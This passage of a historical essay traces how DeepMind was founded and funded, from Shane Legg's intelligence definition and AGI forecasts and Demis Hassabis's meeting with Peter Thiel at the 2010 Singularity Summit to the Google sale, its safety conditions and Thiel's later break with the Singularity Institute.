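where the sum runs over every environment *μ* that a computer could simulate. *V*(*μ*) is the total reward the agent can expect to earn in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. *K*(*μ*) is the length in bits of the shortest program that reproduces the environment, so simple environments count for more. One that needs a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that needs 20 bits has a weight of about a millionth.

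A chess program does well in one fairly complicated environment and badly almost everywhere else, so its score is close to zero however well it plays. A program that can learn thousands of simple tasks passably scores far higher. Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because there is no general method for finding the shortest program. The definition makes no reference to people, so human intelligence has no special place on the scale.

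It also leads fairly directly to the thesis's warning. By definition, a machine with a very high score could achieve a vast range of goals in a vast range of settings, but the formula doesn't require those goals to be good for anyone. Legg concluded that such a machine would have nearly absolute power and that people should prepare for it well in advance.

After Legg finished his doctorate, the Singularity Institute's Canadian arm gave him a $10,000 prize, according to a speaker's biography posted for one of his London talks (estropico, 2009). Speakers usually supply such biographies, so the detail probably came from Legg. The prize was small, but it suggests that people at the institute knew and liked his work about two years before he came to their conference.

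### Legg's forecast

By 2009 Legg was a postdoctoral researcher at University College London's (UCL) Gatsby Computational Neuroscience Unit, supervised by Peter Dayan. That December, in his blog's annual review of predictions, *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* (Legg, 2009), he expected the fastest supercomputers to reach 10^18 calculations per second by 2020. He thought this meant that the main obstacle to AGI would no longer be computing power but finding the right algorithms.

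Chalmers agreed about the bottleneck, but Legg expected researchers to get past it much sooner. He thought the most likely year for AGI was 2025. His average estimate was 2028, because he gave some weight to the 2030s, and he was 90% confident that it would arrive between 2018 and 2036.

Legg's optimism came from neuroscience. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives rewards and learns which actions lead to more reward. The brain appears to use a version called temporal-difference learning, in which it predicts future reward and corrects each prediction using a slightly later one, although people had often told Legg that reinforcement learning had nothing to do with AGI. Legg argued that if the brain does this, it can be part of a design that works, and that every such hint narrows the range of designs researchers have to search. He admitted that the cortex was a "really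 tough nut to crack" and didn't expect neuroscientists to understand it soon. He expected machine learning to produce a substitute within ten years, perhaps from deep belief networks, an early form of deep neural network.

Carl Shulman objected in the comments that nobody should be 90% confident of such a narrow range without explaining why other experts disagreed. He mentioned Josh Tenenbaum of MIT, who knew both AI and neuroscience and disagreed very strongly. Legg first replied, "Let's hope that he's right." He thought Tenenbaum's approach, cognitive science, was unlikely to help much with AGI, but that doesn't really answer Shulman's objection.

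Legg had explained why an early arrival would be bad news a few weeks before, in a talk to about 50 people at Birkbeck College in London on 31 October. *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's* (Wood, 2009) describes his final slide. Legg supposed that by the early 2020s, desktop computers would be powerful enough, and researchers would understand both deep belief networks and the brain's reinforcement learning fairly well. Many groups would then build brain-like AGI. Some would get promising results, which would give them access to supercomputers a thousand times faster than a desktop. Superintelligence might then appear suddenly, before there was a practical theory of Friendly AI.

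In the same talk, a year before DeepMind existed, Legg discussed MC-AIXI, an approximation of AIXI that real computers could run. This single program had learned noughts and crosses, small mazes and a simple Pac-Man, with no strategy for any of them built in.

Another of Legg's 2009 blog posts, on how to fund safe AGI, partly explains why he would help to build AGI despite these fears. He had the impression that the Singularity Institute would trust only a centrally coordinated project with a provably correct design, and he thought that relying on a single project of this kind would almost certainly fail. He wanted an organisation that worked like a venture capital firm. It would back several promising teams, drop those that got nowhere and develop general ideas about safety in the meantime. When one team began to make serious progress, the effort would shift to making its design as safe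 as possible. This plan depends on the leading team having time to stop and do that, which it might not have in the Halloween scenario, where many groups are working on similar designs.

### Demis Hassabis

Hassabis, born in north London in 1976, took up chess at four and by thirteen was the second-best player in the world for his age. According to Millicosm's *Book Review*, he decided at a tournament in Liechtenstein when he was twelve that the brilliant people around him were wasting their brains on a board game. As a teenager he wrote Theme Park, a video game about running an amusement park, for a company called Bullfrog. The game sold millions of copies. Bullfrog's head offered him the equivalent of more than a million dollars to stay, but he went to Cambridge to study computer science.

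In the summer of 1997, soon after IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Hassabis told a Japanese board-game master that he would one day build a program to beat the best human player at Go. He had therefore wanted to work on AI for more than a decade when he met Legg.

Hassabis founded a games studio, Elixir, in 1998. Its main project was *Republic: The Revolution*, a political simulation with hundreds of characters, each with its own personality. No home computer of the time could run the game as he envisioned it, so the team resorted to showing it on specially powerful machines. Elixir eventually released a reduced version to lukewarm reviews, and Hassabis closed the company in April 2005. Charles Matthews, who had taught him Go at Cambridge, told Hodson he believed Hassabis had started Elixir simply to learn how to manage people. The journalist Sebastian Mallaby, who wrote the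 Hassabis biography *The Infinity Machine* (2026), thinks the studio failed because Hassabis demanded too much of his engineers.

Hassabis then took a doctorate in neuroscience at UCL under Eleanor Maguire, which he finished in 2009, according to Academia Europaea's *Demis Hassabis*. His best-known paper found that people with amnesia also have trouble imagining new experiences, which suggests that memory and imagination are connected. In 2018, an Australian team questioned the findings of his doctorate. He wanted to know how the brain acquires and keeps knowledge, so that a machine could do it in a similar way. He told the Summit in 2010 that AGI should borrow the brain's general methods, such as replaying experiences during sleep, without copying its wiring or relying on rules written by hand. In December 2009, Legg had written something similar about hints from neuroscience.

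Mallaby writes, in a passage quoted in LessWrong's *Book review*, that Hassabis "was never part of the Singularity crowd" but shared one of its assumptions. He thought superintelligence was most likely to be safe if a single project built it, which Mallaby calls the "singleton" scenario. Hassabis imagined a group of elite scientists working on it in a secluded research centre.

Mallaby relied partly on more than thirty hours of interviews with Hassabis, who by then had a Nobel Prize and some reason to play down any connection with a scene that Mallaby places "on the borderline between visionary and weirdo". But his verdict fits what Hassabis was doing before 2009. At an event in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Fellows’ Book Launch Series*, Mallaby also said he thought Hassabis hadn't visited America until his postdoctoral work, which would make it unlikely that Hassabis attended earlier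 Summits.

### Why they started a company

Hassabis and Legg met at the Gatsby Unit, where Hassabis held a fellowship in 2009 and 2010, divided between UCL, MIT and Harvard. David Silver, a Cambridge classmate who had programmed for Elixir, was another possible partner. He shared Hassabis's interest in AI, but he had left the studio burnt out and, by Millicosm's account, still felt bruised. Legg had the technical background and knew people Hassabis didn't. Millicosm calls him Hassabis's link to the world of Kurzweil, Hutter and Yudkowsky.

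Both men could have pursued academic careers, but judging by Legg's blog, a university might not have suited the project. In a comment on his 2009 forecast, he told a reader that most AGI researchers he knew left the term out of their papers for fear that colleagues would label them cranks. Researchers with that fear could hardly name AGI as their goal in a grant application. Hassabis already knew how to run a company and had seen one fail because its technology was too ambitious.

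In an interview that Versolexis transcribed, Hassabis recalled that he and Legg had extrapolated from trends in computing and algorithms and expected AGI to take about 20 years. Academic grants and venture capital funds usually run for much less time.

There was still some reason to hurry. In *The Teenies*, a blog post of predictions for the 2010s, Legg expected more groups to start AGI projects, particularly from 2015, and to become "increasingly mainstream, serious and well funded". One reader replied that this sounded more like a wish. If Legg was right, though, anyone who started in 2010 would have about five years with little competition. Hassabis similarly told Fortune (2026) that he knew they would have the field to themselves "for about four or five years". He also gave this as a reason for staying in London, where there were talented people whom American companies overlooked. Hassabis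 was speaking with hindsight, but Legg's post shows that at least one founder was thinking along these lines early on.

The third founder, Mustafa Suleyman, was a friend of Hassabis's from north London. He had dropped out of Oxford and set up a telephone helpline for young Muslims. Years earlier, Hassabis had told him that the world needed grand simulations to solve its hardest social problems, an idea he later tried to build into *Republic*. Suleyman was more interested in practical uses of AI, such as in hospitals, and Millicosm says he never believed in the Singularity. So Legg was the only founder who came from the community that the Summit served.

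### Why they wanted Thiel

Hassabis had previously tried to raise money in London for Elixir. According to Mallaby, one investor took him to lunch, gave him far too much to drink and offered him a job as a currency trader because he was good at chess. By 2010 Hassabis had heard that California had real venture capitalists.

Hodson wrote in 2019 that Hassabis had never said why he wanted Thiel in particular, though it is easy to see why Thiel stood out. He was the Singularity Institute's patron and already took AGI seriously. He had told the 2009 Summit that he most feared that the Singularity would take too long to arrive, because the world needed new technology to ward off economic decline. According to LessWrong's review, he was also comfortable backing DeepMind partly because it went so clearly against conventional opinion. Mallaby says that there was "no plan B", since nobody else was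 crazy enough to invest in an AI company whose first product was more than a decade away.

Thiel was a strong chess player too, and Hassabis planned to use this. "I was preparing for that meeting for a year," he told the New York Times, in remarks that Business Insider repeated. If he meant a full year, he had chosen Thiel by about August 2009. Legg gave no hint of a company in public that autumn. In December he wrote that he hoped to spend most of the next year studying possible substitutes for the cortex, and mentioned a paper he might write with colleagues at Gatsby. Legg may have been keeping the plan private, or Hassabis may have prepared for a little less than a year.

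Hodson also reports that Hassabis spent a year trying to get invited to the Summit, and calls his lecture there an "alibi" for getting a minute with Thiel.

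## How did the 2010 Summit lead to Peter Thiel's investment in DeepMind?

Hassabis spoke briefly with Thiel at a party at Thiel's house on the weekend of the Summit, 14–15 August 2010. He and Legg also gave talks that weekend. The talks set out much of what DeepMind went on to do, but no account of the investment says that Thiel heard either.

### The two talks

Hassabis seemed nervous on stage. He said he would be talking about "different approaches to building", stalled, and then said "AGI". Hodson writes that it was as though Hassabis had just realised he was stating his ambition out loud. His shyness about the word was odd at a Summit, because several speakers in earlier years had openly said they were building AGI. But Hassabis had spent the previous few years among academics, who mostly avoided the term.

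He described two existing approaches and rejected both. In one, programmers write what a mind knows as explicit rules, which cover only the situations the programmers thought of. In the other, researchers copy the brain in fine detail and run the copy on a computer. This requires an enormous amount of measurement, and much of the detail may have nothing to do with intelligence.

Hassabis wanted something in between. The neuroscientist David Marr had separated three questions about any part of the brain: what problem it solves, what procedure it uses, and how the cells carry out that procedure. Hassabis wanted to learn the procedures. If neuroscientists could identify one, programmers could rebuild it in whatever way suited a computer and ignore the cells.

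His example of replay shows how this might work. The brain appears to run through recent experiences again during sleep, and Hassabis thought this helped it draw general lessons from particular events. A program can do something similar without simulating neurons.

DeepMind's first famous program, in 2013, was a neural network that learned to play seven Atari video games using only the picture on the screen and the score. Successive frames of a game look nearly the same, and a network that learns from them in order tends to overwrite what it learned earlier. So the program stored its experiences and trained on a random selection of them, which mixed moments from different points in its play, according to a tianpan.co summary of Mallaby's biography. Computer scientists had tried this in the early 1990s, so the idea didn't originate with Hassabis's talk, but the talk anticipated an approach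 his company would find useful.

Legg spoke about measuring intelligence, the subject of his thesis. Nobody can calculate the exact score his definition of intelligence gives a program, so researchers can't use the definition alone to determine whether this year's program is better than last year's.

Sampling avoids part of this problem. A tester generates short computer programs at random, with each extra bit of length halving a program's chance of coming up. Each program serves as an environment in which the agent tries to earn reward. Simple environments come up more often, so a plain average of the rewards gives them extra weight, as the definition requires. The average gets steadier as the tester adds more environments. Legg and a colleague, Joel Veness, published a working test of this kind in 2011. The test still depends on the programming language the tester picks, since a program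 that is short in one language may be long in another.

The two talks complemented each other because Legg had a way to tell whether a program was becoming more general, and Hassabis had an idea of where to look for better methods. The Atari work can be read as a small version of Legg's test, with seven games as the environments and one program that DeepMind didn't adjust between them.

Neither talk seems to have attracted much notice. The public argument after the weekend was between Kurzweil and the biologist PZ Myers, about reverse-engineering the brain. Hassabis had spoken about much the same problem, but he was then a little-known neuroscientist and Kurzweil was famous.

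### The party

Thiel's town house overlooked San Francisco's Palace of Fine Arts, where the institute had held the 2007 Summit. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), a New York Times history of the AI companies, reports that Hassabis walked into a cocktail party at the house and saw a chessboard in the living room. He had already planned to talk about chess. "I thought that would be my unique hook in," he told the newspaper.

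His hook was a remark about the bishop and the knight. Chess players usually value each at about three pawns. A bishop can cross the board in one move but can never leave the colour it starts on, while a knight makes only short jumps but can eventually reach any square. Which is better depends on the position, so exchanging one for the other changes the character of the game even though the material count stays level.

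The room was full of people with technology ideas to pitch. Hassabis had read up on Thiel and knew that he had played chess as a junior, so he chose not to open with his business plan. According to the tianpan.co summary, he instead asked Thiel why chess was such a remarkable game, and offered the tension between the bishop and the knight as the answer. Thiel hadn't thought about the game in quite this way and was interested enough to agree to a meeting.

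Hassabis has said he had "literally one minute" with Thiel at the party. The Times describes the party but doesn't say how long they spoke. The two accounts are compatible, since a guest can spend an evening at a party and get only a minute with the host. The Summit itself was held in a public hall by the bay, although the tianpan.co summary places it in Thiel's "California mansion".

Accounts also differ on how Hassabis met Thiel. Metz and colleagues write that Yudkowsky introduced them. According to Millicosm's *Book review*, Mallaby's biography says that Legg brought Hassabis to the Summit and introduced him to Yudkowsky, who then introduced both Hassabis and Legg to Thiel. This fits what else is known: Legg had known of Yudkowsky since the talk at Intelligenesis in 2000, Yudkowsky had known Thiel since about 2005, and Hassabis was the newcomer. Some retellings leave Yudkowsky out. Business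 Insider's *DeepMind's cofounder Demis Hassabis is a chess champion who landed funding* (2023), for example, describes Hassabis arriving at the party with his chess idea and winning Thiel over. Leaving Yudkowsky out makes the chess story simpler, but it isn't evidence that he played no part.

The evidence for the introduction is good but not perfect. Cade Metz had already reported it in the Times in 2021, and Mallaby, who interviewed Hassabis at length and spoke to many of his colleagues, gives a compatible version. The *Ego, fear and money* article draws on more than 80 interviews but doesn't name its source for the introduction.

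The chess story is less well supported than its many retellings suggest. Business Insider took it from the Times, and the tianpan.co summary took it from Mallaby. All the quotations come from Hassabis, who was certainly there, but the story flatters him and he has told it many times. He probably did talk to Thiel about chess. It is harder to know whether the remark won him the meeting, because Yudkowsky, whose institute Thiel had been funding for more than four years, also introduced them.

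### The pitch

The founders made their pitch the next day. Business Insider says that Thiel met Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman, but the Times says only that Hassabis's "group" made the pitch, and *Book review* mentions only Hassabis and Legg going to America to look for money. Suleyman wasn't a speaker at the Summit, so he had less reason to be in San Francisco that weekend. He may still have made the trip, or a journalist may have written "cofounders" and then filled in both names.

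The accounts disagree more about how quickly Thiel made up his mind. In a 2017 talk, Hassabis said that Thiel "decided to invest within the first meeting". According to Metz's book *Genius Makers* (2021), Thiel at first thought the plan might be a bit much, then kept discussing it for some weeks with the founders and his partners at Founders Fund.

Hassabis was present, so his version deserves weight, but he was speaking seven years later, and a quick decision makes a better story. His own account also suggests that the decision took some time. Hassabis recalled that Thiel had never invested outside the United States, and perhaps not even outside the West Coast. Thiel regarded Silicon Valley's power as "sort of mythical" and doubted that anyone could build a successful big technology company elsewhere. He wanted the company to move to California. "Eventually we convinced him that there were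 good reasons to be in London," Hassabis said.

Most likely, Thiel liked the idea at the first meeting but took longer to accept the location and settle the terms. Even when an investor quickly decides he wants a deal, his firm still has to agree to it. Thiel's doubts about London were reasonable, since he was being asked to fund a company with no product, run by people he had just met, more than five thousand miles from his office.

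### The company and the money

DeepMind had a name and a logo at the Summit but did not yet legally exist. Companies House's *Company Overview for DEEPMIND TECHNOLOGIES LIMITED*, the entry in the British government's register of companies, gives the date of incorporation as 23 September 2010, about five and a half weeks after the Summit. The company was then called Friars 2022 Limited, and the usual founding date, 15 November 2010, is when it changed its name. It had a director named Tom Pickthorn and another company as its secretary, which suggests that it was a "shelf company", one that a professional firm registers in advance and later hands over to a customer.

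| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 14–15 August 2010 | Hassabis and Legg speak at the Summit |
| 23 September 2010 | Friars 2022 Limited comes into existence |
| 15 November 2010 | It becomes DeepMind Technologies Limited |
| 8 December 2010 | The company files Hassabis's appointment as director and Suleyman's as secretary |
| 22 December 2010 | It issues shares; total face value £280.00 |
| 23 February 2011 | David Gammon becomes a director |
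| 25 February 2011 | It issues more shares; total face value £638.38 |
| April 2011 | It files the appointment of Luke Nosek as director |

Metz and colleagues write that Thiel "soon" agreed to invest, and that the founders then named their company and were building their machine by the fall of 2010. This order is slightly off, because the name was already on Hassabis's slide in August. The name came from deep learning, neuroscience and Deep Thought, the supercomputer in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*.

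The dates at Companies House also suggest that the formal investment took longer than the story of a one-meeting decision implies. Nosek was a co-founder of PayPal and a partner at Founders Fund, and investors often take a board seat. Since the company filed his appointment to the board in April 2011, the shares it issued on 25 February are more likely to be Thiel's than those it issued in December, which may have gone to the founders. If so, about six months passed between the party and the issue of Thiel's shares. The founders could have started work before then with their own savings, money from someone else, or an advance from Thiel.

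Thiel and his firm invested £1.4 million, which the Times converts to roughly $2.25 million. According to *Genius Makers*, this was 70% of a first round of £2 million. Jaan Tallinn, a future DeepMind board member, invested only in later rounds, as he explained in a comment correcting the online post *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*.

The tianpan.co summary gives a lower dollar figure for the £1.4 million, roughly $1.85 million, which implies an exchange rate of $1.32 to the pound. Sterling was never that low in 2010 or early 2011. It averaged about $1.55 over 2010, which would make the investment about $2.2 million, and about $1.61 in February 2011, which gives $2.25 million. A rate of $1.32 is typical of the years after Britain's 2016 vote to leave the European Union, so somebody probably converted the sum at a recent rate. The Times's figure matches the February rate,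 but because the Times was rounding, this is only weak further evidence connecting the money with that month's shares.

The size of Thiel's stake is harder to establish. The amounts in the table are face values, which are often a tiny fraction of what investors pay, so they don't show the price of a share. The known terms are the sum invested, Nosek's seat on the board and the company's freedom to stay in London.

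### What the Summit itself contributed

The Summit gave Hassabis and Legg a reason to be in San Francisco and a respectable way to meet Thiel. Legg had little need for that respectability, but Hassabis was an outsider asking for money to build something most scientists thought was far off. His place on the programme showed that the organisers, at least, considered him worth hearing. It probably also got him into the party, though none of the accounts specifies who was invited.

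Yudkowsky made the introduction, and the relationships behind it were older than the conference. The Summit provided a weekend when Hassabis, Legg, Yudkowsky and Thiel were all in the same city and Thiel had opened his house to guests. The talks may have mattered very little.

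## Where did DeepMind's later money come from?

DeepMind had nothing to sell in its first three years, so it lived on investors' money. Thiel's £1.4 million was most of the first funding round (a sale of shares to investors). Two more rounds followed before Google bought the company in January 2014. Thiel's firm, Founders Fund, still held more shares than any one founder at that point, but it had refused to lead the third round. That refusal is a large part of why DeepMind was for sale.

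### Nosek, Tallinn and the second round

Thiel heard DeepMind's first pitch, but his partner Luke Nosek championed the company inside Founders Fund. According to Shortform's *Sebastian Mallaby, Biographer of Demis Hassabis* (2026), a summary of an interview with Mallaby, Nosek argued for the investment when most people regarded AI as a dead end, and he flew to London for board meetings. Thiel encouraged his partners to make unpopular bets like this on their own judgement.

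According to Companies House, Nosek became a director on 23 February 2011, two days before DeepMind issued the shares that probably went to Founders Fund. The timing makes the connection even more likely.

Judging by the share issues listed at Companies House, the second round ran from 28 December 2011 to March 2012. Its size is uncertain. Mallaby says DeepMind raised more than $50 million in all before the sale. Subtracting about $3 million for the first round and about $25 million for the third leaves something over $20 million for the second. That is a lot for a company that had raised £2 million ten months earlier, so Mallaby's total may be too high or include money from outside the three rounds.

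Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn says his fund invested in DeepMind's second and third funding rounds and ended up with about 1% of the company.

Tallinn became a director on 23 December 2011, the same day as Legg and Suleyman and five days before the first shares in the second round were issued. An investor with 1% rarely gets a board seat, so the founders probably wanted him for more than his money. He was already close to the Singularity Institute, whose staff had told Karnofsky in February 2011 that he was a supporter. Legg knew the same people, so Tallinn probably came to DeepMind through the institute's supporters and not through Founders Fund. It is harder to say whether a Summit had anything to do with it.

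### Musk's lunch

Elon Musk's route to DeepMind is much clearer. About two years after the pitch to Thiel, Hassabis met Musk at a conference organised by Founders Fund, which had invested in Musk's rocket company, SpaceX. Hassabis then arranged a tour of SpaceX's headquarters, and the two had lunch in the cafeteria.

As Metz and colleagues tell it, Musk told Hassabis he wanted to colonise Mars so that people could escape overpopulation and other dangers on Earth. Hassabis replied that this would work as long as superintelligent machines didn't follow people there and destroy them. Musk hadn't thought of that and was speechless. He soon invested in DeepMind to be closer to the people building the technology, breaking his informal rule against investing in companies he didn't run.

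Hassabis was in effect warning Musk about DeepMind's own product, which was an odd way to sell shares in the company. But the warning suited Musk, who already spent a great deal of money on trying to protect humanity from disaster. Bostrom had made a similar appeal to philanthropists at the first Summit. Musk's investment, however, came through Thiel's firm. The Summit contributed by helping Hassabis reach Thiel two years earlier.

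### The round that fell short

For the third round, the founders wanted $65 million, with Founders Fund as lead investor. The lead agrees the price and terms with the company and usually puts in a large part of the money, and other investors then follow. So when Nosek rang Hassabis and Suleyman to say that his partners no longer wanted to lead, the whole round was in trouble. (The call and the sums here come from summaries of Mallaby's biography. One of them gets the dollar value of Thiel's first investment wrong, so the sums could be slightly off as well.)

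The partners' main worry was that DeepMind didn't look like a business. It had no product or revenue and didn't seem to want either. A venture capital fund typically has to return its investors' money within about ten years, and the founders thought AGI would take twice that long. They had been open about this from the start, but a firm can invest £1.4 million because one partner is enthusiastic much more easily than it can lead a $65 million round.

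Thiel had reportedly given up on investing further by late 2012, because DeepMind had become too expensive and too mainstream. What happened to Geoffrey Hinton that winter helps explain how an AGI company could seem too mainstream in 2012. Hinton, a professor at the University of Toronto, and two of his students had just built a neural network that recognised objects in photographs with surprising accuracy. The Chinese internet company Baidu offered them $12 million to join it. They held an auction instead, and stopped the bidding at $44 million so that they could join Google.

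DeepMind was one of the bidders and dropped out early. Thiel had liked the company in 2010 partly because hardly anyone else would have invested in it, and now some of the world's richest companies were bidding for the same kind of people.

Suleyman looked for a replacement and turned to Solina Chau, the founder of Horizons Ventures, which invests the money of the Hong Kong billionaire Li Ka-shing. She had met Hassabis in 2012 and was interested in the science. DeepMind had originally offered her only $2.5 million in shares, less than she wanted, but she now put in $13.6 million. Founders Fund contributed $9.2 million, though it wouldn't lead the round, which closed at just over $25 million. That was about $40 million short of the target, and not much more than half of what Google had paid for Hinton and two students.

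Chau is the only large backer with no known connection to the Summit or Thiel's firm. Thiel's existing investment may have reassured her, but she seems to have formed her own view of Hassabis.

It isn't clear when the round closed. One summary of Mallaby's book puts the crisis in late 2013, which doesn't fit well with Thiel losing interest a year earlier. Companies House lists share issues on 28 March, 16 April, 14 June and 2 December 2013, so the money may have come in instalments. Bart Swanson joined the board on 11 June, and new directors often join when a company raises money. This is weak evidence that the investors settled the terms in the first half of the year. If so, the December shares could have been a late instalment or something else, such as shares for staff.

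### Three would-be buyers

Hassabis had always told his employees that DeepMind would stay independent, because he thought this was the best way to keep its technology from becoming dangerous. But according to Metz and colleagues, Google and Facebook were both trying to buy it by the end of 2012, and Hassabis had seen from the Hinton auction what they would pay for researchers. DeepMind had about fifty researchers by 2013, and even the full $65 million wouldn't have let it match those salaries for long.

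DeepMind's losses after the sale support this. In 2015 it lost £54.3 million, of which £44.3 million went on payroll and related costs. If Mallaby's total is about right, DeepMind lost more in that one year under Google than it had raised from investors in all the years before the sale.

Google's interest came from its chief executive, Larry Page, who had seen DeepMind's program play Atari games. Musk may have encouraged that interest by boasting to Page about his investment in DeepMind. At a party that Musk gave in Napa Valley in 2013, Page took Hassabis for a walk and argued that building a company big enough to pursue AGI would take up most of his career, and that he could instead use the computers and money Google already had. The argument appealed to Hassabis, who disliked fundraising and wanted to do science.

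Musk was alarmed. He told Hassabis that Page shouldn't control the future of AI, and he worked with Nosek to raise the money to buy DeepMind themselves. Accounts of how far they got don't agree. One has DeepMind rejecting a bid from Musk, while another says that no formal terms ever reached the board. Musk may simply have made an informal offer that Hassabis didn't take seriously. Hassabis wanted a buyer who could supply enough computing power, and without Thiel behind him it was doubtful that Musk could raise that kind of money. So Founders Fund's loss of interest hurt DeepMind's chances of independence twice, first in the third round and then here. (Losing DeepMind to Google was later one of Musk's reasons for helping to start OpenAI.)

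Facebook offered a lower price per share than Google but large bonuses for the founders, who would have made more money from its deal. Hassabis went to dinner at Mark Zuckerberg's house and steered the conversation from AI to virtual reality and 3D printing. Zuckerberg was equally excited about all of them. Hassabis has said this decided him against Facebook, because he wanted a buyer who understood why AI would matter more than the other technologies.

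Metz and colleagues give a different reason: Zuckerberg wouldn't accept the founders' safety conditions. Both reasons may have counted, though the dinner story sounds like one Hassabis has told before. The investors had a simpler reason to prefer Google, since they gained nothing from bonuses for the founders.

### The price and who received it

Suleyman did much of the negotiating with Google. He first talked about research budgets rather than a price, so that the two sides had already discussed what DeepMind would need by the time price came up. Google's negotiator proposed paying about $10 million for each of 30 to 40 core researchers, or $300–400 million. The founders said this was just under half of what the company was worth, and they used Facebook's interest to push the price up. Zuckerberg later said, apparently with good humour, that Hassabis had used him to get a better deal.

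The final price was about $650 million, although some reports say $600 million. All six of DeepMind's directors resigned on 24 January 2014, and the sale became public two days later.

The table shows what the main outside backers held. The share counts come from Pulse's *Peter Thiel's fund owned more shares than DeepMind's cofounders*, a repost of Business Insider's analysis of the company's annual return. Tallinn's figure comes from Tallinn himself. The dollar values are approximate because they assume a price of $650 million and treat all shares alike, though investors' shares often carry special rights.

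| Backer | Stake at the sale | Approximate value | Route to DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders Fund | 27.4% | $178 million | the 2010 Summit weekend |
| Elon Musk | 3.1% | $20 million | Founders Fund |
| Jaan Tallinn | about 1% | $6.5 million | probably the Singularity Institute's circle |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 0.08% | $0.5 million | no known link to the Summit or Founders Fund |
| Horizons Ventures | – | – | no known link to the Summit or Founders Fund |

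Thiel's fund owned more of DeepMind than any one of the three founders, but less than the three combined. They held 30.7% between them, including Hassabis's 20.9%. Pulse reports that the fund owned more than all three founders, which is true only if their stakes are counted separately.

A DeepMind spokesperson also told Business Insider that the founders "always held a board majority", but the register of directors at Companies House shows that they didn't always hold a majority of seats. For most of 2011, Hassabis was the only founder on a board of three, with Nosek and David Gammon. The founders held three of five seats from December 2011, but only three of six after Swanson joined in June 2013. The company's rules may have given them extra votes. If not, they needed the support of at least one other director to get the sale through the board.

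### The conditions

The founders insisted that nobody use DeepMind's technology for military purposes, and that an independent board of technologists and ethicists oversee any AGI the company built. Mallaby adds a third condition, that DeepMind stay in London and run its own research. Google and Facebook had both wanted it to move to Silicon Valley, as Thiel had in 2010, but Google agreed to all three conditions.

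These terms were unusual, since companies being sold normally bargain over money and jobs. The sellers turned down a bigger personal payout partly to get promises about a technology that didn't exist yet. That is decent evidence that they meant what they said about the danger, though it doesn't show whether the promises were worth much.

Staying in London worked out well. In an interview summarised by Shortform, Mallaby and his host credit the sale with about $10 billion of research spending over the following decade, much more than any venture capital firm had offered.

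The other two conditions fared worse. The ethics board first met on 14 August 2015, more than a year and a half after the sale, in a conference room beside Musk's office at SpaceX. It never met again, and Google never published a list of its members. Google eventually replaced it with a company-wide set of AI principles. By 2024, DeepMind employees were circulating a letter that objected to Google's military contracts and cited the terms of the 2014 deal.

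Hassabis has since said that safety isn't really about governance structures, and that a board probably wouldn't do the right thing in a crisis. He may be right, but he had made a board a condition of selling the company. After the sale, the founders had no shares or board seats they could use to enforce that condition, and neither did Nosek, Tallinn or Musk.

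## Which other funders and future lab figures passed through the Summits?

Several Summit speakers later funded AI companies or AI safety research, or founded organisations that do such work. Some of them may have met at a Summit, but others are linked only by having spoken at the same one.

The links fall into three grades. In a *first contact*, two people met because of a Summit and something came of it. For example, Hassabis and Thiel met at a party on the Summit weekend, and an investment followed. In a *strengthened contact*, two people already knew each other, and a Summit brought them closer or kept one of them giving money. A *shared programme* means only that both names are on the list of speakers. This is weak evidence of a connection, because the 2009 Summit fitted more than 20 speakers into two days, and a speaker could give a talk and leave.

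None of the cases in the table is a known first contact.

| Speaker | Years | Link to | Grade | What would raise the grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peter Thiel | 2006, 2007, 2009, 2011 | the Singularity Institute | strengthened contact | nothing, since he was a donor before the first Summit |
| Jaan Tallinn | 2011, 2012 | the Singularity Institute | strengthened contact | nothing, since he first met Yudkowsky in a café |
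| Max Tegmark | 2011 | Tallinn | shared programme | either man recalling a first meeting in New York |
| Christopher Olah | 2012 | the founders of Anthropic | shared programme | a job or introduction that Olah traced to the weekend |
| Dileep George and Scott Brown | 2011 | Founders Fund | shared programme | a later investment that grew out of a conversation there |
| Peter Norvig | 2007, 2012 | the institute's ideas | shared programme | Norvig crediting a Summit talk for his interest in them |
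| Ray Kurzweil | all seven | Google | shared programme, with Norvig | evidence that Norvig helped to recruit him |

### Thiel's giving and his break with the institute

The conference didn't introduce Thiel to the institute, but it kept bringing him back, and he was still a donor after the last Summit.

MIRI's *Top Contributors*, a list from April 2026, shows a total of $1,627,000 from Thiel's charity, the Thiel Foundation. The dates and sizes of four gifts are known. Thiel offered $100,000 for the 2005–06 matching drive. In May 2007 he put up $200,000, half the matching money for another drive. He gave $250,000 in the year before Karnofsky's interview with the staff in February 2011. The Thiel Foundation's *Return of Private Foundation* (2015), its tax filing for 2014, shows another $250,000. If MIRI's total includes all four gifts, they make up about half of it.

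These were not large sums for Thiel. The 2014 grant was about 3% of what his foundation gave away that year, and less than half of what it gave to the SENS Foundation, which researches ageing. Over about a decade, he gave the institute less than he and his firm invested in DeepMind's first funding round.

His support ended around 2015. MIRI now lists his foundation as a past contributor, which means it has given less than $500 in the last five years.

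Thiel described his change of mind in a talk at the Oxford Union, and the blog post *Peter Thiel’s second thoughts about funding Eliezer Yudkowsky and friends* (2023) includes a transcript of the passage. As he remembered it, the institute used to push for faster progress, with a little care about the dangers. When he caught up with people there in 2015, they no longer seemed to be pushing. He said the group had turned into "some kind of escapist Burning Man camp" and had gone from transhumanism to something "Luddite".

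He thought a post that Yudkowsky wrote in April 2022 confirmed this. In it, Yudkowsky announced a strategy of "Death with Dignity", because humanity wasn't going to solve the problem of making AI safe. (He published it on April Fools' Day, though most of it reads as sincere.)

The dates Thiel gives don't fit the institute's history very well. Yudkowsky had turned against hurrying by 2003, before Thiel donated anything, and the institute had made survival its official mission by 2010. Thiel's foundation still made a large grant in 2014.

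The institute stopped running the Summit shortly before 2015. For seven years, the conference had featured both Yudkowsky's worries and Kurzweil's optimism. After the institute sold it, mostly the worries remained. Thiel had told the 2009 audience that his greatest fear was that the Singularity would take too long, so he and Yudkowsky probably disagreed all along, and the Summit may have made that easier to overlook.

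Thiel came to think that the institute's ideas were a problem for AI companies too. *The Optimist* (2025), the journalist Keach Hagey's biography of OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, describes a dinner in Los Angeles in November 2023, shortly before OpenAI's board briefly dismissed Altman. Thiel warned Altman there that Yudkowsky had "programmed" half of OpenAI's people to believe in his ideas. Half is surely an exaggeration, and Thiel himself had helped pay to spread those ideas.

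### Tallinn read the essays first

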